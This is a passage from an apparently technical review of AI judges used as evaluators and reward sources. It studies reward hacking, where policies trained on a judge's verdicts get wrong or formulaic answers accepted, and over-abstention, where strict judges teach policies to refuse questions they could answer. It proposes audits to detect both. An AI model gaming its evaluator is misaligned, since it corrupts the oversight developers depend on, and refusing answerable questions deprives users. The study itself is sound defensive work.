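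The self-reports were highly reliable, with internal consistency of at least 0.93 for every trait, but they had little relation to behavior. Their correlation with the human ratings averaged 0.09, while the human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 on average. Using two types of self-report question also revealed a disagreement that one type alone would have hidden. In one type, models rated statements, and in the other, they chose what they would do in a scenario. Even when both types targeted the same tendency, they ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07).

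The results for responsiveness, meaning how much a model adapts to and engages with the user, show why the choice of methods matters for judges. The models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings, although the human and judge ratings correlated at 0.59. If a single factor explained all three correlations, self-reports and human ratings should correlate at 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31 or higher. The shortfall suggests that the judges' ratings and the self-reports share an influence that the human ratings lack, perhaps a common idea of what a good assistant sounds like. With only 25 models, it could still be chance. Length and formatting don't explain the link between the judges' ratings and the self-reports, which remained after adjusting for both.

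*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a geometric version of the multitrait-multimethod design. It represents each answer as a point in a space where answers with similar meanings lie close together. The traits are where a model's answers lie, how wide an area they cover and how much they move when the prompt changes. The methods are ways of changing the prompt, such as paraphrasing or translating it. The framework treats the observed movement as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error. If answers move a lot after translation but little after paraphrasing, it attributes the movement to the change of language rather than to general instability.

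The proposal organizes nine existing metrics into a table of traits and methods, but the table can't yet be tested against Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Most of the methods apply to only one trait, so the table lacks the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which revealed judge A's general impression. The proposal treats judges only as another source of instability. Sakhawat and colleagues also exclude formal logic, arithmetic and code, because changing one character can reverse the meaning. This rules out many of the tasks on which developers can most easily check a judge.

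Research on judges has mostly covered the first criterion. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that early studies validated judges by correlating their scores with human scores, which tests only convergence. They cite evidence that judges often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. Human raters may also confuse them. Xiao and colleagues proposed a multitrait-multimethod matrix for evaluating summaries that treats individual raters as the methods, and found that the human ratings they analyzed did not separate the intended qualities cleanly.

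Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, have data that come close to a full design. Seventeen judges and eight people scored 1,600 summaries from 16 systems for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. They fitted separate models to the judges' and people's scores:

log-odds of the next higher score = summary's quality − rater's severity − severity for that criterion − threshold for that score

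The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. With only the larger judges, the rank correlation was 0.41, and it rose to 0.69 when the five crowdworkers were also excluded, leaving three experts. Cong and colleagues then examined how far scores deviated from the model's predictions. On consistency, 74.7% of the judges' cases had deviations above the judges' overall median, compared with 50.8% for the human raters. On coherence, the human raters had the higher share, at 57.3% compared with 34.8% for the judges.

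Cong and colleagues treat large deviations from their model's predictions as a sign that a case is hard to judge. But the model assigns each summary a single quality value for all four criteria, so the scores of a fluent summary with a factual error would deviate even if every rater scored it perfectly. A multitrait-multimethod analysis of the same scores could distinguish such differences between criteria from errors by the judges.

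As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full multitrait-multimethod study of judges and the policies they train. Such a study would train each policy on one judge's scores and collect its answers before and after training. Several judge families, experts and executed tests would then score those answers on at least three qualities. If training taught the policy to make a good impression, scores from the judge used in training would rise for every quality, while scores from the experts and tests would improve little.

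### When the qualities really are related

The most common objection is that good answers tend to be good in several ways. Someone who understands compound interest is more likely to explain it clearly, so a judge's correctness and clarity scores should correlate somewhat. A correlation of 0.72 within one judge therefore doesn't prove a halo effect. The evidence for one in the worked matrix is that the experts' correctness and clarity scores for the same answers correlate at only 0.24.

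This comparison can easily go wrong because good writers tend to have several skills. In Sunkavalli's essay study, scores for different skills correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges and 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters, who scored other essays. Sunkavalli therefore used the correlations that remained after adjusting for overall quality and severity. These averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the human raters, which suggested a stronger halo effect in the judges.

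However, the judges and humans had scored different essays on different skills. When both scored the same traits of the same English essays, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the judges' median was 0.19 and the two human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the judges' median was 0.37 and the human values were 0.53 and 0.59. The human values had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to the human scores alone. Sunkavalli therefore considers the question unresolved. An auditor should at least compare judges and experts on the same answers, with the same criteria and in one analysis.

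Campbell and Fiske advise including at least two traits that should be unrelated. Correctness and length might work if the auditor selects answers so that long ones are no more accurate than short ones. The auditor can also edit answers to separate correctness from clarity, for instance by putting a wrong interest rate into a clear explanation or making a correct one unclear. If judge A's clarity score falls when only the interest rate changes, correctness is affecting its judgment of clarity.

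*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) uses a similar control for scoring rubrics. It mixes a rubric's criteria with generic statements about quality and with criteria from a related but wrong subject. Raters should give the real criteria higher relevance ratings than these controls. If they rate all of them highly, they can't tell relevant criteria from ones that merely sound good.

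### When few methods are available

Auditors also have few truly different methods. Judges from different companies may share training data, experts are expensive, and executed tests cover only some qualities. Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly distinct methods as the minimum for convergent validity. Where independent methods aren't available, they advise varying the source of the data, the role of the observers or the scoring procedure as much as possible. To measure clarity, an auditor could ask readers questions about the loan after they read the explanation, which tests whether they understood it rather than whether they liked it.

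When two methods disagree, the matrix alone doesn't show which is at fault. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. The last two can arise when the methods define the trait differently. Chehbouni and colleagues found that three studies of judges compared them with human raters who had been given different instructions for fluency. The human raters had considered only whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One of the studies also asked about word choice, and another left fluency undefined. Before calling judge A's 0.45 a failure, the auditor should check that the judge and the experts used the same definition of correctness.

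### Why reliability formulas fail for judges

Formulas from classical test theory, such as KR-20, need neither a second method nor a reference. But with only one judge, they can't separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers.

As a control, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* calculates each coefficient for the correct verdicts as well as the judge's. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.72% of the individual verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with the same error rate, changing how much the answers varied moved KR-20 between 0.01 and 0.68.

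Two other coefficients, the dependability index and Livingston-Lewis accuracy, do not measure how often a judge correctly passes or fails an answer. For the correct verdicts, which are 100% accurate by definition, the dependability index was between 0.54 and 0.68 and Livingston-Lewis accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.85. Livingston-Lewis accuracy was below 1 because it treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set and counts chance variation in that sample as error. The judge's actual accuracy on these decisions was between 90% and 96%.

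Methods that vary the prompt learn something about the judge but can still confuse it with the answers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates reliability as:

reliability = variance in quality ÷ (variance in quality + error variance)

It treats a low value as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. But reliability also falls when the answers vary less in quality, even if the judge's errors are no larger. Suppose judge A's random errors have a variance of 0.25. If the quality of the answers has a variance of 2.25, the judge's reliability is 0.90. If the policy improves until nearly all its answers are good and the variance in quality falls to 0.25, the judge's reliability falls to 0.50.

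## When the judge is the reward: wrong answers it accepts

An audit measures a judge's errors on the answers a policy writes at one point in its training. If the judge then supplies the reward, training makes the answers it accepts more common, including wrong ones, so the audit's false-accept rate goes out of date even if the judge doesn't change.

Suppose policy P gets 70 of 100 finance questions right and can't solve the other 30. Six of its wrong answers contain mistakes that the judge always accepts, and 24 contain mistakes that it always rejects, so the false-accept rate is 20%. If each round of training doubles the odds that a wrong answer is of the accepted kind, those odds go from 6:24 to 24:6 in four rounds, and the false-accept rate reaches 80%. The judge accepts 63 of the 70 right answers throughout, so reported accuracy rises from 69% to 87% while true accuracy stays at 70%.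 Selection among the policy's ordinary mistakes is enough to cause this, without any strategy for fooling the judge.

### Self-play on school mathematics

Zhou measured this effect in self-play, where one model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts. The main experiment used Qwen3 4B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without an answer key. It then trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question. Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions against an answer key that was not used in judging or training.

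| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| True accuracy | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge-truth gap | 51 points | 74 points |
| False-accept rate (one run) | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The judge was already far too lenient before training, and afterwards its verdicts barely separated right answers from wrong ones. In self-play the judge could have changed along with the policy, so Zhou also had the original, untrained model judge the new answers to 128 of the questions. It accepted 89% of the wrong answers, up from 65%, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed. With Qwen3 8B the rate rose from 44% to 93%. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty.

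A control run replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge-truth gap changed by less than 1 point, so the inflation came from the judge's reward, not from DPO.

Selection can produce the same effect without training. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then picked one that it accepted as correct. Choosing from 16 programs instead of taking one raised the judge-truth gap from 20 to 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

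### The same wrong answers pass other judges

Zhou then gave the 4B policy's answers to judges that had taken no part in its training. These are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one run:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
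| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Training affected the three-family panel least in this run. Over three runs, the panel's false-accept rate after training averaged 65%. Even in this run, requiring all three judges to agree was hardly stricter than using Llama alone. All three accepted 581 of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, they would all have accepted about 497, or 0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568 = 47%.

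Zhou emphasizes that the errors transfer between families, but the table also shows that the false-accept rate rose more for the Qwen judges (20 to 25 points) than for Gemma (15) or Llama (9). A judge from another family therefore gave some protection, though Gemma gave little because it had accepted most wrong answers from the start.

When training rewarded the policy only for answers that all three judges accepted, the panel's false-accept rate rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3 14B, which was not part of the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. True accuracy did not change.

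### Why counting approvals doesn't help

Zhou gives a mathematical reason for the panel's failure. The argument assumes that a judge without a reference responds to how plausible an answer looks, and that no judge is less likely to accept a wrong answer when it looks more plausible. It also assumes that the judges decide independently once plausibility is fixed, which is the most favorable assumption for a panel. The panel can use any rule under which an extra approval never turns acceptance into rejection, such as a majority vote or unanimity. Under these conditions, the panel is at least as likely to accept a wrong answer when it looks more plausible, and is nearly certain to accept one that every judge is nearly certain to accept.

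For unanimity, the argument also gives a lower limit:

panel's false-accept rate ≥ product of the judges' false-accept rates

In a numerical example, three judges each accept 20% of clumsy wrong answers and 90% of convincing ones. Training shifts the policy's wrong answers from 80% clumsy to 80% convincing.

| Rule | Clumsy answers accepted | Convincing answers accepted | False-accept rate before | False-accept rate after |
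|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 90% | 34% | 76% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 97% | 28% | 80% |
| All three must accept | 1% | 73% | 15% | 58% |

The majority is better than a single judge before training and worse afterwards. Unanimity remains the strictest rule, but its false-accept rate almost quadruples.

The proof shows only that counting approvals can't turn rising plausibility into more rejections, not that panels are useless. It also assumes that all the judges respond to plausibility in the same direction, which doesn't hold for a judge that runs the code or works out the answer separately. The proof doesn't cover methods like CARE either. But CARE takes the strongest common factor to be quality, and after this kind of training that factor might well be plausibility.

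### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou greatly reduced false accepts by requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which was still in view. The policy's answer counted as accepted only if the two matched. On the 128-question sample, the ordinary judge accepted 89% of the trained policy's wrong answers, while the judge that wrote its own answer first accepted 1.2%, or about one answer. A Llama 3.1 8B judge using the same method accepted 3.5%. Telling the ordinary judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain only lowered the rate to 71.9%.

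If a judge really works out its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore:

false-accept rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy on those questions

Qwen3 4B solved 93% of the questions when it couldn't see the policy's answer, so a judge that recomputed answers independently should accept at most 7% of wrong ones. The recomputing judge accepted 71.9%, about ten times that, so its answers can't have been independent of the ones it was checking. Zhou calls this anchoring, as psychologists would.

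Anchoring may not explain the whole improvement, because the comparison also changed other things. It replaced the judge's opinion with a check for an exact match between two numbers. The ordinary judge's reply format also put the score before the explanation, which may have left little room to work through the problem before scoring.

The method also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play with a judge that solved each question without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so the policy didn't learn much mathematics.

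Committing to its own answer first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the task. On the programming problems, with Qwen3 8B choosing from 16 programs, this step cut the gap from 38 to 23 points. With Qwen3 1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which rules out most advice and essays.

Making the judge commit to its own answer first doesn't remove mistakes that the judge and policy share either. In the multiple-choice version of the invented audit, judge A chose the same wrong option as policy P on 11 of the 30 questions that P got wrong. If it had to commit first, judge A would accept those 11 answers, a false-accept rate of 37%, compared with 47% when it just read P's answers. The choice of model family still matters, since judge B, from the other family, would accept 4 of the 30,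 or 13%.

### When the gap can grow large

Since the judge-truth gap can't exceed the policy's error rate, Zhou kept that rate high on purpose by making the policy answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning switched off. The effect was much smaller when the policy was usually right:

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
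| Qwen3 4B, mathematics without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The experiment is therefore best read as representing tasks near the limit of a policy's ability. In the third row, the gap is small because the policy gave few wrong answers, though the judge still accepted 54% of them after training.

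Inflation didn't always occur, even when accuracy was low. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two, while accuracy stayed near 24% in all five. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the effect was weaker, probably because the judge started out strict, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers.

### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

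In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the same thing happens when the judge is a separate model that never changes. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with GRPO, using eight judges in twelve policy-judge pairings. Each judge read a question and a solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. The more strongly the judge leaned toward yes, the higher the reward.

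Wang describes a judge's discrimination by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. For the damage done by training, Wang uses the fooled fraction:

fooled fraction = (false-accept rate now − rate at the start) ÷ (1 − rate at the start)

A value of 1 means that the judge now accepts every wrong answer. These are six of the twelve pairings, with the later false-accept rates averaged over steps 101 to 150:

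| Policy | Judge | AUC at the start | False-accept rate | Fooled fraction | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 33% → 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 33% → 21% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |
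| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on 200 held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 points at any checkpoint in any pairing. Unlike in Zhou's experiments, accuracy often fell, and it collapsed with the weakest judges. The accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one solution, the policy worked out three numbers correctly and then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

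When accuracy stays flat under a judge, the judge's rewards may be the cause, or the training might not have improved the policy under any reward. To distinguish these, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges' rewards caused its lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its training may have been too short or too weak to improve it under any reward.

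Judges that discriminated better at the start tended to have a lower fooled fraction. Over the twelve pairings, the rank correlation between the fooled fraction and the starting AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge had the lower fooled fraction. But size is a poor guide across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show. Even the best judge's false-accept rate nearly tripled.

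The twelve pairings of judge and policy can't show whether being fooled depends on the judge's own discrimination or on its advantage over the policy, which Wang measured by comparing the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the two explanations make nearly the same predictions, and the difference between the two measures' correlations with the fooled fraction had an interval of −0.95 to 0.00. One planned comparison counts against the advantage explanation. The Qwen 3B judge had a bigger advantage over the 0.5B policy than the Qwen 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet the 3B judge was fooled about 3.5 times sooner in training. The intervals are also too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies.

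These results also don't show what happens when the policy is much better than its judge. The only judge smaller than its policy solved nearly as many problems (58.5% against the policy's 61%). The experiments used only school mathematics questions and judges that answered without reasoning.

Wang also gave a Llama 3.2 3B judge some of the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted in their runs. Answers that had fooled the Qwen 1.5B judge hardly fooled Llama (0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies). For the larger Qwen judges, Llama's fooled fraction was 0.07 to 0.36. Zhou emphasizes stronger transfer, but the two studies disagree less than that suggests. On the same scale, the rates from Zhou's run are 0.17 for the Llama judge and 0.65 for Gemma. How well errors transfer seems to depend heavily on which judge is given the answers.

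### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Some judges that compare an answer with a reference still accept empty or formulaic answers that contain no solution. An auditor can find such flaws by testing the judge, but a policy may never find them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether measurements made before training can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first.

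GRPO can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates. They call the result exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-accept rate for it

This is the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern in each step. The starting policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B, almost never wrote any of the study's 14 patterns (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these amounts between runs so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how easily it passed the judge.

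A pattern took hold in 12 of 36 main runs. The first to do so had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-accept rate in 6 and the highest frequency in 2. In a further test, the researchers added only two patterns and chose them so that exposure contradicted one of the simpler measures. Two of the six runs, each with 256 answers per step, looked like this:

| Run | Pattern | Share of policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first |
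|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

The judge was the same in both runs. Exposure correctly predicted the pattern in all six cases, and the researchers had recorded those predictions before training. It also predicted roughly when the pattern would take hold. In four more runs, the researchers used a rule to block one pattern, imitating a repaired judge, and exposure predicted the correct pattern in three of them.

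A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a comparatively poor predictor of whether it would accept a pattern of wrong answers. On hard questions, one judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted such a pattern in all three of its runs, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, did so in one.

Exploitation happened only on hard questions. GRPO's advantages explain why. On hard questions the judges accepted about a fifth of the answers, so an accepted answer stood out from its group and got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have got on easy questions.

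Exposure didn't predict later changes. In six runs, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more readily. Once nearly every answer in a group has the same pattern, only a pattern the judge is more likely to accept can still spread. An auditor therefore has to repeat the measurement during training.

The study's main weakness is that the patterns were planted. In runs without them, no pattern became established within 300 steps. The method also requires a list of patterns to look for, and it hasn't been tested on ordinary mistakes, such as using the wrong kind of interest. By inference, the same arithmetic should apply to these mistakes, since GRPO treats an empty answer and a miscalculated one the same way.

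### From one audit to regular checks

Before training, the auditor can have the policy answer a few hundred of the training questions several times each. Lyu and colleagues used 16 answers to each of 250 questions. The auditor then sorts the wrong answers by kind, measures how often the judge accepts each kind, and calculates the exposures. For policy P, with 256 answers per step, the results might be:

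| Kind of wrong answer | Share of P's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses simple instead of compound interest | 4.0% | 90% | 9.2 | +0.017 |
| Leaves out a fee | 12.0% | 20% | 6.1 | −0.13 |
| Uses the wrong loan term | 13.9% | 5% | 1.8 | −0.20 |
| Gives a formulaic answer without a calculation | 0.1% | 95% | 0.2 | +0.001 |

The judge is most lenient toward formulaic answers, and the wrong loan term is the most common mistake, but simple interest has the highest exposure. The last column is a refinement by Lyu and colleagues, which takes into account that an accepted answer gains only relative to the rest of its group:

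expected advantage = share × (false-accept rate − average acceptance) ÷ √(average acceptance × (1 − average acceptance))

The judge accepts about 70% of all P's answers but only 20% of those that leave out a fee, so leaving out a fee gets less reward than average. It could still get more than the average for a hard question where the judge accepts only 10% of answers.

Adding up the exposures and dividing by 256 gives the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, here 6.8%. Zhou uses this share as a risk score. In those experiments, the higher a setting's score, the more training inflated the judge's verdicts.

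During training, the auditor scores a fixed set of held-out questions at every checkpoint, with both the judge and the reference. For policy P, this might give:

| Training step | Acceptance | Reference accuracy | False-accept rate | Judge-truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 23% | 0 |
| 50 | 72% | 73% | 25% | −1 |
| 100 | 79% | 73% | 50% | +6 |
| 150 | 87% | 72% | 80% | +15 |

Acceptance rises throughout training. Up to step 50, this is mainly because the answers improve, and after that it is because the judge accepts more wrong ones. The auditor should pause training there, read the wrong answers the judge has begun to accept, and recalculate the exposures before continuing. Accuracy would be harder to interpret without the false-accept rate, since Wang's 0.5B policy hardly improved even when the reward was the answer key.

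The accuracy check should use the policy's most probable answers, not the random samples it writes in training. By step 50 of Wang's experiment with the 1.5B policy and the Qwen 3B judge, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points for random samples, but by only 3.5 points for the most probable answers, which could be chance. The policy had mostly learned to give its most probable answers more consistently, but a developer watching the training samples would have seen steady progress.

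The number of questions matters too, because the false-accept rate is computed only from the wrong answers. With 100 questions and 27 wrong answers, a rate of 50% has a standard error of almost 10 points. With 500 questions and the same share of wrong answers, the standard error falls to about 4 points.

### Re-scoring with another family after training

Some developers check a trained policy by having a judge from another model family score it. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 9B policy to talk with simulated dementia patients. Part of the reward came from a much larger Qwen judge, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 for the main evaluation. They also had the Qwen judge and DeepSeek-V3.2 score 2,000 dialogues by the trained policy. The two judges' total rewards had a rank correlation of 0.91, and their agreement on safety violations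 had a kappa of 0.87. The researchers conclude that the policy probably hadn't learned to exploit quirks of the Qwen family.

That conclusion is reasonable, but two judges that overlook the same fault will also agree. On safety, the judges disagreed on 47 dialogues, and a kappa of 0.87 is then possible only if they flagged about 10% of all dialogues. But on the main test, Claude reported violations in 2.1% of the trained policy's dialogues. The samples differed, but close agreement between two judges evidently doesn't establish how many violations there were.

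The project also compared the AI judge with human experts, which is stronger evidence. Ten caregivers and other experts reviewed 400 pairs of responses, with three of them comparing each pair. The preference implied by the AI judge's scores matched their majority verdict 81% of the time. However, the experts compared quality of care, so nobody measured how many unsafe dialogues the safety judges had missed.

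Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a Qwen3 1.7B policy to reword search queries. The reward combined a measure of the search results with a judge's score on a rubric based on expert opinions. To check whether the policy had only learned to raise that judge's scores, they had two other judges score answers that a separate model wrote from the search results. They gave these judges the correct answer but not the rubric. The average score was 0.755 for the policy trained with the rubric and 0.743 for one trained only on the measure of the search results.

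Because the judges saw the correct answer, this is a better check than a second opinion on plausibility. The policy's searches also found the answer among the top three results more often (up to 74.0%, compared with 71.9%). But the gain in answer quality is only about a tenth of a point on the judges' ten-point scale, and Bansal and colleagues don't report how much it varies between training runs. They also don't report the judges' false-accept rates, so it isn't clear how many wrong answers the judges accepted despite seeing the correct one.

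Re-scoring answers without a reference can be badly misleading. Zhou's published rates for one run imply that the Gemma judge accepted about 81% of the policy's answers before training and 93% afterwards. A developer using Gemma as an independent check would have seen a 12-point improvement, even though the policy still got four out of five questions wrong.

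## When the judge is the reward: right answers it rejects and traits it passes on

If a judge's verdicts are the reward, the policy may stop giving right answers that the judge rejects. Such a judge may still look safer than one that accepts wrong answers, because it tends to understate the policy's accuracy. The effect on training depends largely on whether the rejections follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi call a checker's error systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format, and random if it doesn't. A policy can learn to avoid systematic rejections but not random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built simple patterns of error into an exact checker for arithmetic problems. Depending on the pattern, training slowed down, leveled off too low or collapsed.

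### Answering or abstaining

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied rejections that fall on one kind of question. In 814 GRPO runs, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

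The graders included an answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Those five judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted 50% or 35% of the answers, or as many as the answer key did.

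A judge this strict has to reject right answers, however well it ranks them:

smallest possible false-reject rate = 1 − judge's acceptance rate ÷ policy's accuracy

On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works, 83% of the untrained Llama policy's answers were right. At the strictest threshold, the Qwen judge accepted only 37% of all answers, so it had to reject at least 55% of the right ones. It rejected 56%, close to that minimum, and the trouble came from which right answers it rejected.

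### The capitals of former states

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% probability of being correct, and the threshold was 98%.

Yue and Vance then asked the trained policy about 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama had known 187 of the former states' capitals. Afterwards it refused to name 98% of those 187, but only 1% of the present-day capitals. These are the results for Llama at each threshold:

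| Grader | "I don't know" on test questions | Wrong answers | Known former capitals refused | True reward (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 10% | 11% | 2% | 83.7 |
| Qwen judge, usual threshold | 1% | 18% | 0% | 81.7 |
| Qwen judge, accepts as many as the key | 26% | 6% | 42% | 81.0 |
| Qwen judge, accepts 50% | 48% | 2% | 88% | 74.3 |
| Qwen judge, accepts 35% | 61% | 0.4% | 98% | 69.0 |

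True reward is the training reward recalculated with the correct verdicts. A developer could easily choose the third row, which has a third as many wrong answers as the second row and nearly the same reward.

Strictness alone accounts for part of the loss. As a control, Yue and Vance graded with the answer key but rejected enough right answers at random that the policies abstained about as often as those trained by the strictest judges. Llama refused 50% of the former-capital questions and Qwen 19%. At the milder threshold in the third row, Llama lost only 5% with random rejections, compared with 42% under the Qwen judge, so most of that loss came from which answers the judge rejected. The 42% is an unstable average, though, with single runs ranging from 10% to 68%.

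The losses extended beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama policies trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of those that the untrained policy had answered confidently and correctly. The figure was 42% for policies trained with random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key.

### Changing twelve verdicts

To find out whether the twelve training answers about former states caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the Qwen judge with a fixed list of its rejections at the milder threshold. They made two versions of the list, identical except that all twelve answers were accepted in one and rejected in the other, and trained Llama three times with each.

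With the twelve accepted, the policies refused 5% of the other former states' capitals (0%, 1% and 13% in the three runs). With the twelve rejected, they refused 90% (79%, 93% and 100%). Verdicts on 1.6% of the training questions had decided whether the policy answered nearly a whole category. A similar test with a strict Mistral judge's rejections varied the number:

| Rejected, of the twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
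|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why so few verdicts are enough to teach a policy to abstain. Suppose the policy answers "Rome" seven times in a group of eight and "I don't know" once. If the judge accepts "Rome", each "Rome" gets an advantage of +0.38 and "I don't know" gets −2.65. If it rejects "Rome", the signs flip, and "I don't know" gets +2.65. If the policy answers "Rome" all eight times, every reward is equal and it learns nothing from the question. So the policy probably has to start abstaining on questions where it is less sure, and it then learns from the rejections where else to abstain.

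A grader's treatment of neighboring questions also affects what the policy refuses. Some of the hand-built graders rejected whole kinds of question but none about capitals, and the policies trained on them kept answering at least 98% of the questions about former capitals. Another grader rejected 8 of Llama's 12 answers about former states and two thirds of its other answers about capitals. Llama then refused 95% of the questions about former capitals and 60% of those about present-day ones. A sharp boundary between former and present-day capitals appeared only when the grader rejected answers about former states and accepted most other answers about capitals.

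The difference between former and present-day states was larger in the trained policies than in the judge. When Llama named the right capital, the strict OLMo judge would have rejected the answer 84% of the time for former states and 46% of the time for present-day ones. The policies trained with that judge refused 89% of the time for former states and 5% of the time for present-day ones.

### Why overall figures and a jury miss the loss

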